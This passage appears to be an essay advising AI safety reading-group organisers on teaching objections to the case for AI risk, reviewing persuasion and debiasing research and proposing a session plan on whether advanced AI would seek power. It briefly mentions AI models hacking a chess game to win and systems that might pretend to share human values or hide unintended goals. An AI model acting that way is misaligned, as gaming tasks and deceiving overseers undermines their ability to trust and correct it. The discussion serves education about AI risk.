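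Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming readings weren't clearly more effective than the WIRED article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. We also don't know whether the other 24 stopped because the reading put them off or because they were busy.

None of the four texts made the sceptical case, so the survey can't show how objections affect motivation. It does show that leaving objections out doesn't guarantee readers will be convinced, because some raised their own. One wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." A course that had anticipated this complaint could have responded to it with some evidence.

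The link Field found between familiarity with AI safety and concern also appears in answers about switching AI off. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and Field recruited most of his safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship. The correlation could therefore exist even if learning the terms never changed anybody's mind, so organisers can't conclude from it that participants will become concerned if they learn enough.

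### Why committed people moved so little

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer test in 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31, slightly more than AGI Strategy takes.

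The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried experts' median fell from 25% to 20%. Even this change did not come entirely from hearing objections. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

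Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. They differed more in what they found convincing. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous. They also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the fact that intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

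*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which four months of discussion hardly moved either side, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. This may not be unusual to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars seldom abandoned their theories but often came to see where each one applied.

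Students may be less resistant to objections than the institute's participants. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, and many had spent years forming their opinions. A student who first heard about AI risk last month has had far less time to do so. At Harvard, 60% of those who knew a little about the subject changed their answers, compared with 20% of the experts. Objections probably affect newcomers most, which gives organisers a reason to worry about dilution and makes it more important to choose fair readings.

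The collaboration is more reassuring about people who have already joined the field. After eight weeks with well-prepared sceptics, the median worried expert still put the risk at 20%, which is easily high enough to justify working on it. One sceptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of disaster as they would to a 25% chance. So a participant whose estimate falls a long way may still be willing to help.

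### If objections make people more committed

If answered objections do strengthen conviction, an organiser who only wants recruits has a reason to include them. But including an objection because people will end up surer that it is wrong is a persuasion technique. That is in tension with the other arguments for inclusion, which were that participants need objections to judge the case and make an informed choice.

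An argument can be both persuasive and honest. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* finds that persuaders mostly don't have to choose between arguing well and winning. Messages were slightly more persuasive when they stated their conclusion openly, named their sources, spelled out their reasoning or answered objections. People who find the case for concern more convincing because they have seen good replies to its critics are responding to evidence.

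A recent experiment with chatbots supports this. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. When researchers told the AI to provide relevant facts and counterarguments but not to try to persuade, belief still fell by nearly 12 points, about as much as when the AI was trying to persuade. Most of the effect apparently came from the counterarguments themselves. But the researchers could rely on facts that contradict conspiracy theories, and nobody has comparable facts about a future AI's goals.

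Discussing objections can make a false claim more convincing, as the wartime experiment shows. Both radio programmes told soldiers that the war would last at least two years after victory in Europe, and the one that discussed both sides was better at convincing high-school graduates. Japan surrendered little more than three months after that victory, following the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack, which neither programme had mentioned.

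Whether the motive matters depends on how it affects the reading list. Suppose two organisers, Ruth and Joe, both hope that a session on objections will bring in recruits. Ruth asks informed critics which objections are the most serious, assigns them in the critics' own words, and doesn't mind if the discussion ends without an answer. Although she hopes to gain recruits, her participants still get what they need to judge the argument, and Tom gets the reasons relevant to his degree.

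Joe tries out several objections and keeps the ones that leave people more worried, such as "we can just unplug it". He drops Grace's comparison with faces. His participants see one objection after another fail, and reasonably expect the rest to fail too. This is filtered evidence again, and it is harder to detect than a one-sided list because the course seems to cover both sides. It also won't backfire as the Army's programme did, at least at first, because newcomers don't know which argument is missing. Joe can't defend his session by appealing to truth-seeking or informed choice.

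Most organisers will have mixed motives for including objections. They could ask whether they would keep the session on objections if they learned that it reduced applications for AI safety jobs by a tenth. If they would drop it, they are using objections as a sales technique; otherwise, they can welcome any extra conviction as a side effect.

### When losing someone is a cost

A student's departure isn't always a loss. If she leaves because she doubts premise 2 and her doubts are sound, the course has kept her from spending years on a problem she would have been wrong to prioritise. If her doubts are mistaken, the field has lost a researcher, though it has also avoided training someone who didn't believe in the work. An organiser can't tell which has happened just by assuming that the case for concern is correct.

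Another student might leave because his facilitator had no reply to Narayanan and Kapoor and he assumed that nobody did, although the AI Futures Project has replied to them. That would be a real loss, caused by the missing reply rather than the objection, and a page of notes for the facilitator might prevent it.

It also matters when people leave. Suppose ten of the 100 participants in a one-sided course take AI safety jobs, but four quit the field within a year after meeting serious objections for the first time. Seven participants in a similar course that includes the objections take such jobs, and none of them leaves for that reason. After a year, the one-sided course has six people left in the field and the other has seven. The four who quit have also lost a year, and perhaps a place at university. If only two had quit, the one-sided course would still be ahead. These numbers are invented,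 and we can't learn which case is closer to the truth from organisers' recruitment figures, because they don't count people who later leave the field.

The evidence so far doesn't show whether including objections reduces the number of useful researchers, increases it or makes no difference. Organisers who want to leave objections out can argue that, if the danger is real and close, losing even one good researcher to a mistaken doubt could matter enormously. That argument assumes that objections reduce the number of useful researchers overall.

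### An experiment that would help

Organisers could find out by randomly assigning groups to two versions of a course. They should randomise whole groups, because participants who talk to each other every week can't follow separate syllabuses. Both versions would cover the five premises in the same number of hours. One would spend an hour and a half on serious objections and the best replies, each in the words of someone who believes it. The other would spend that time on further material supporting the case for concern. Each facilitator would lead one group of each kind, so the better facilitators didn't all end up with the same version.

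The organisers would measure belief, understanding and career action before the course, at the end, and a year later. They would need a lot of participants. The figures below assume groups of eight, slight similarity between the answers of people in the same group (a twentieth of the variation is between groups), and the usual target of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For belief, they also assume that participants' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

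| Outcome after a year | Difference to detect | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of catastrophe | 5 percentage points | About 1,060 |
| Share who can explain a serious objection and the best reply | 50% or 60% | About 1,040 |
| Share who have started work or further study in AI safety | 5% or 7% | About 6,000 |

If a third of participants didn't answer the final survey, these numbers would need to be 50% larger. BlueDot trained 3,500 people in 2024. At that rate, it could recruit enough people to study belief and understanding within a year, but would need nearly three years to study careers. A single university group couldn't recruit enough people for any of these studies, but the organisers Kairos supports might be able to together.

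The analysis has to include everyone who started, even those who left in week two. If it included only people who finished, a session that drove away every sceptic would appear to have converted them. People who hold the objections should grade how well participants explain those objections, without knowing which version each participant took. To track careers, the organisers could check public profiles as well as asking participants, since those who have left the field may be less likely to reply.

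The final survey should also test for inoculation. Participants would read two unfamiliar arguments against the case for concern, one that people on both sides consider strong and one they consider weak. Those who had learned to judge arguments would change their estimates more after the strong one. If the course had only made them resistant to objections, they would dismiss both.

Applicants should know before they enrol that the course has two versions. Anyone in either version who is thinking of leaving a degree or a job should immediately hear the objections that apply to them, even though this would make the comparison between the versions slightly less clear.

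If the version with objections lowered people's estimates but not the number who took up the work, organisers would have little reason to leave the objections out. If fewer people took up the work, the result would be harder to interpret, and organisers would need to look at the answers of those who turned away. If those people could explain the case for concern and why they rejected it as well as the people who joined could explain why they accepted it, the session probably taught them well. If they could only say that experts disagree, the session probably needs better teaching.

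## Ways of teaching the disagreement

After choosing good objections and making time for them, an organiser still has to decide what participants will do with them. The six methods below can all work, but any of them can turn into token inclusion.

| Method | What the facilitator has to do | How it can become token |
|---|---|---|
| A separate week of critiques | Know the objections to every premise at once | It comes after people have made plans, or consists of a long list that nobody reads |
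| An objection paired with each reading | Learn one objection a week and protect the time for it | The group always runs out of time, or reads only an opponent's summary |
| A debate with assigned sides | Give both sides good material and keep the contest friendly | The better speaker wins, and nobody asks whether the argument was good |
| An invited sceptic | Find someone who holds the view and let them answer replies | The group rebuts the guest after the guest has left |
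| A written case against one's own view | Read each one and question its author | People choose objections they already know how to answer |
| Private probability estimates before and after | Collect them and ask what changed | Nobody looks at them again |

### One week or every week

A separate week for objections lets a group consider them together, which matters because small doubts compound. Someone who gives each of premises 1 to 4 a probability of 80%, then lowers the last three to 70%, cuts their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from about 41% to about 27%.

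The drawback is that the critiques come long after most of the arguments they dispute. By week seven, few people will remember exactly which step of the argument Grace disputes with the comparison to faces. The facilitator also needs to know the whole opposing case at once, and a facilitator who doesn't may fill the time by defending the course, as in Banerjee's satirical account of the "What do you think?" week.

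Pairing an objection with each reading avoids both problems, and research on science teaching gives it some support. A refutation text states a common misconception and explains why it is wrong. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) pooled 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people and found that these texts improved learning by 0.41 standard deviations. At that effect size, the average reader of a refutation text would do better than about 66% of the people who learned in other ways. But the misconceptions studied had known answers, so the result supports putting an argument and an objection side by side, but not teaching every objection as a mistake.

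### Arguing one side and then the other

In an ordinary debate, the facilitator assigns sides and participants try to win. Someone who has to defend Narayanan and Kapoor will at least read them carefully, but may ignore a good reply. *A Comparative Analysis of Two Methods for Guiding Discussions*, which compares debates with a more cooperative method, notes that the focus on winning sometimes leads to quarrels.

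The cooperative method is constructive controversy, also called structured academic controversy. Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000), in *Constructive Controversy*, describe how it works in a group of four, split into two pairs:

1. Each pair studies its assigned side and prepares the best case for it.
2. The pairs present their cases while the others take notes.
3. They argue freely, asking for evidence and attacking weak reasoning.
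4. They swap, and each pair presents the best case for the side it has been attacking.
5. They drop both sides and write a joint report giving their best judgement.

The table compares students' results with those from three other kinds of learning. The effects are in standard deviations, with the number of comparisons in brackets. In the quick-consensus groups, students held back disagreement and compromised as soon as they could.

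| Outcome | Compared with quick consensus | Compared with debate | Compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement and quality of decisions | 0.68 (15) | 0.40 (6) | 0.87 (19) |
| Understanding the other side | 0.91 (9) | 0.22 (2) | 0.86 (1) |
| Motivation to learn more | 0.75 (12) | 0.45 (5) | 0.71 (4) |
| Liking one another | 0.24 (8) | 0.72 (6) | 0.81 (3) |

These are large effects for a teaching method, but they are likely to be smaller in a reading group. Most groups already have open discussions, and the table doesn't compare constructive controversy with those. The six results comparing its effect on achievement with that of debate varied so much that the true average difference could be close to zero. The people who developed the method also did much of the research, and some of the students were children. *Can conflict be constructive?* (1981), which found gains in achievement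 and in understanding of both sides, tested sixth-graders.

A study of university students was less encouraging. In *Effects of controversy on learning in cooperative groups*, Smith, Johnson and Johnson had 36 engineering students spend five days on hazardous waste and five on energy production. Achievement and attitudes were about the same whether students used constructive controversy or sought agreement. The study was small enough that it could have missed a moderate benefit, but a weekly group has only two hours for an issue rather than five days.

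We also don't know whether the method gives people more accurate beliefs about questions that nobody can yet answer. The joint report could make their beliefs less accurate. If one pair has argued for a 10% chance that premise 2 is true and the other for 80%, they may settle on 45% just to finish. An AI safety group should let people record where they still disagree.

Johnson and colleagues found that controversy works badly when people compete or attack each other. Students need to be able to criticise an idea without implying that whoever raised it is stupid, and to restate a view accurately before replying. A facilitator can demonstrate both: "You're saying that a model trained on enough human writing will pick up our values. I think that's the best reason to doubt premise 2, but does it apply to a model that only pretends to share them?"

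### Sincere dissent and role play

In debates and constructive controversies, people often argue for things they don't believe. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks this loses most of the value of disagreement. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment in which groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured a low award. Nemeth's team scripted the messages on the screens, so each participant read that two of the others also favoured a low award.

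In some groups the remaining person agreed too. In others that person argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, using the same arguments in both cases. Afterwards, participants who had faced a sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original opinion.

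Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would help. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same scripted objections each time. Participants either didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew she believed it. None of these versions helped. People produced more and better solutions only when the dissenter was sincere and hadn't been asked to play a part. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to role play because they can't change the mind of someone who is acting.

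Other research also favours real disagreement but finds some use for role play. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups with a devil's advocate. But Roberto (2012) reports that groups solving a mystery did much better with a devil's advocate than without one. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to persist with a losing investment when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

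These experiments don't apply directly to a reading group, where participants get to know each other over several weeks and need to judge premise 2 well, not come up with more ideas about a management problem. Role play may do less harm in a constructive controversy than in Nemeth's experiments, because everyone argues both sides and then says what they really think.

Her findings do give facilitators a reason to look for doubters already in the group. If a participant thinks powerful AI is 50 years away, the facilitator should invite her to explain why, and shouldn't thank her for "playing devil's advocate". In the second experiment, asking someone to play devil's advocate removed the benefit, even though everyone knew she meant what she said.

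If nobody in the group has serious doubts, the organiser can invite an outside sceptic. Good critics were once scarce, but a local economist or computer scientist who finds the case for concern unconvincing may be enough. The guest should see the best reply to their objections beforehand and have time to answer it. A commenter on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* praised an animal advocacy conference for including a panel where some people argued that effective altruism had done their movement more harm than good, although the movement had received over $100 million through it.

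Nemeth thinks dissent improves people's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong, so a guest sceptic needn't be an exceptional critic. But newcomers may judge all sceptics by the one they meet. An organiser can reduce this risk by also assigning a strong critical essay.

### Writing the case against yourself

Participants can also look for objections to their own views. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Facilitators should therefore give participants a specific task, such as considering how their view could be wrong, rather than just asking them to be open-minded.

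*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of such methods, describes a prompt that would suit a reading group. Participants asked themselves whether they would have thought a study equally good if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Someone worried by the experiment in which models hacked a chess game could ask whether a similar experiment in which models played fairly would have reassured them. If not, the original experiment shouldn't worry them as much as it does.

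The benefits of considering the opposite vary. In an experiment on supplier ratings, *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* found that it reduced the influence of a high earlier score by about 0.3 standard deviations on some ratings but had no clear effect on others. The review also describes a study in which considering an alternative helped only if people found it plausible, so newcomers who know only weak objections may gain little from the exercise.

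Asking for too many objections can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires*, told students how a nineteenth-century war had ended and asked for either two or ten ways in which the other side could have won. The students then estimated how likely that outcome had been. The average estimate was 45% among those asked for two ways and 24% among those asked for ten, compared with 55% among students who didn't know the result. People who struggled to find ten ways apparently concluded that there weren't many. A participant asked for ten objections to premise 2 might similarly decide that it is nearly certain, so it is better to ask for one or two.

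It also helps to supply good objections instead of relying on participants to invent them. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, gave 251 people false information and later retracted it. Writing an explanation of why the opposite might be true had a medium effect on the opinions that remained, while reading counterarguments had a very large effect and took less effort. Those counterarguments opposed a claim the researchers knew was false, so Grace's essay probably won't have as large an effect. The result is still a good reason to let participants read a critic before they write.

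A big decision may justify a more demanding exercise. In Schlitz's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm that requires a long memo against each purchase after its staff have decided to buy. The writer spends several days on the memo and then has to answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close as a group can get to having a real dissenter. Few participants would do that much work for an introductory course, but Tom could reasonably spend a weekend writing the case for finishing his chemistry degree before he leaves it. His facilitator, or preferably someone outside the group, could then question him about it.

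Private estimates take only a few minutes and make it harder to copy others or misremember an earlier view. A participant could also write down the number that a thoughtful opponent would give. The review describes people who guessed quantities such as the weight of a grand piano. They were more accurate when they averaged their own guess with the guess of an imagined person who disagreed with them than with the guess of one who agreed. Premise 2 can't be measured like a piano's weight, so participants shouldn't average the two numbers automatically, but a large gap between them is worth discussing.

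### When the facilitator can't answer

All these methods can fail if the facilitator doesn't know how to respond to a good objection. A facilitator who took the course as a student last term may remember the argument that AI systems will seek power but never have heard anyone dispute it. When a participant asks why a system that follows millions of simple rules would want power, the facilitator may change the subject or confidently answer a different question.

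The Centre for Effective Altruism has tried to screen for this problem. In a comment on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, the leader of its university groups team wrote that interviewers put several counterarguments to prospective organisers. The team most often declined to support groups because their organisers seemed to agree with the ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them. It told these applicants to study the arguments, usually by reading, and encouraged them to apply again. It sometimes accepted people with gaps in their knowledge because students are still learning, and it admitted making mistakes.

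This is a sensible test because agreement alone is little evidence of understanding. But the centre was screening people who wanted to run effective altruism groups, not discussion leaders in general, and applicants can memorise replies before an interview. An AI safety group could instead watch a prospective facilitator lead a 15-minute practice discussion in which someone who knows the objections well raises one that has no complete answer. The facilitator would pass by restating the objection accurately, giving the best reply they know and admitting what that reply leaves unsettled.

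Better guidance may not be enough. Another commenter pointed out that existing advice already tells facilitators to guide the conversation and not to persuade people. A member of the centre's online programmes team, who was considering changes to the curriculum, guessed that much of the problem comes from how people treat each other rather than from the readings. If so, facilitators need practice in receiving criticism, which a new reading list won't give them.

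A third commenter suggested making it normal to ask, "What is the strongest counterargument to the claim you just made?" This habit could help even an inexperienced facilitator. The commenter had heard from a professor that students increasingly avoid giving the strongest version of an opposing view, in case others think they believe it. If the facilitator asks everyone this question, including people who doubt the case for concern, nobody has to worry that others will mistake their answer for their own view. The facilitator should also answer it about their own claims.

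The question can become a formality if the group accepts any answer and moves on. A useful follow-up is to ask whether anyone finds the counterargument convincing, since someone who believes it may prompt more thought than the person who had to come up with it.

### A two-hour session on premise 2

Many teachers avoid intellectual conflict because they have no procedure for it, according to *Energizing Learning* (2009). The plan below gives facilitators a procedure. It combines methods that researchers have mostly tested separately, so it is a plan for organisers to try and improve.

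The session is for eight people who have not prepared. They discuss one claim from premise 2: if companies use roughly today's methods to train AI systems that outperform people and pursue long-term goals, some of the leading systems will try to gain power nobody meant them to have.

The reading in favour is an extract from 80,000 Hours' article on power-seeking AI. The reading against is an extract from Grace's essay, covering the comparison with faces and the machine that tidies a house by following rules. Each is about 1,500 words, so someone who reads 200 words a minute can finish both in 15 minutes.

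| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | The facilitator reads out the claim and explains the swap |
| 5–10 | Everyone silently writes a probability and one reason for it, then hands it in |
| 10–30 | Everyone reads both extracts and takes notes |
| 30–40 | Participants form two groups of four, and each pair prepares its assigned side |
| 40–50 | Each pair presents its case for five minutes |
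| 50–65 | The pairs question and criticise each other's arguments |
| 65–70 | Break |
| 70–80 | The pairs swap sides, take four minutes to prepare, and present for three minutes each |
| 80–100 | Each four drops the assigned sides and writes a joint judgement, including any disagreement that remains |
| 100–105 | Everyone silently writes a second probability and what changed it, if anything did |
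| 105–115 | The two groups compare judgements and list the objections they couldn't answer |
| 115–120 | The group chooses one objection to return to, a person to look into it, and a date |

While people are reading, the facilitator privately sorts the first estimates. If the estimates are 90, 80, 75, 70, 60, 50, 30 and 10%, the people who wrote 30% and 10% should go into different groups of four. Each group then has at least one member with real doubts, who can speak sincerely when members stop arguing their assigned sides.

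In one group, the pair arguing for the claim might start with the models that hacked a chess game, then explain why a system with almost any long-term goal would benefit from more resources. The other pair might reply that image generators learn faces well from examples and that customers may prefer systems that pursue goals less relentlessly. After the swap, the first pair has to defend Grace's objections and may notice how little the chess example shows about seeking power. The second pair may realise that the image generator example doesn't address deception, because deception wouldn't help an image generator produce faces.

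A group of four could write a short joint judgement, such as "We agree that training can produce goals nobody intended. Three of us think a capable system might hide them, and one thinks developers would usually notice. Better tests for deception would change our minds." This is more informative than an average of their four estimates.

The facilitator shouldn't judge the session's success by whether the second estimates rise or fall. Someone who stays at 70% but can now explain the best objection has learned something too. If everyone moves in the same direction, the facilitator should ask whether one extract was better written or one speaker was unusually persuasive.

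The list of unanswered objections belongs in a document that everyone can edit, and the group should return to each objection, because a list that nobody revisits would be another form of token inclusion. One entry might read: "How could anyone distinguish a system that has learned our values from one that is pretending? A reliable way would weaken premise 2. Priya will report in week five." That week, Priya gets five minutes to explain what she found, and the group decides whether the objection has been answered, succeeds, or remains open. If it succeeds, the facilitator runs later sessions on the assumption that premise 2 may be false.

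Groups with less time can split the plan across two meetings. AI Safety USC runs groups of five to ten people that meet for one to two hours a week. A group with only an hour could stop after the pairs have criticised each other's arguments, then swap sides at the start of the next meeting. Participants would then have a week to think about the side they will defend.
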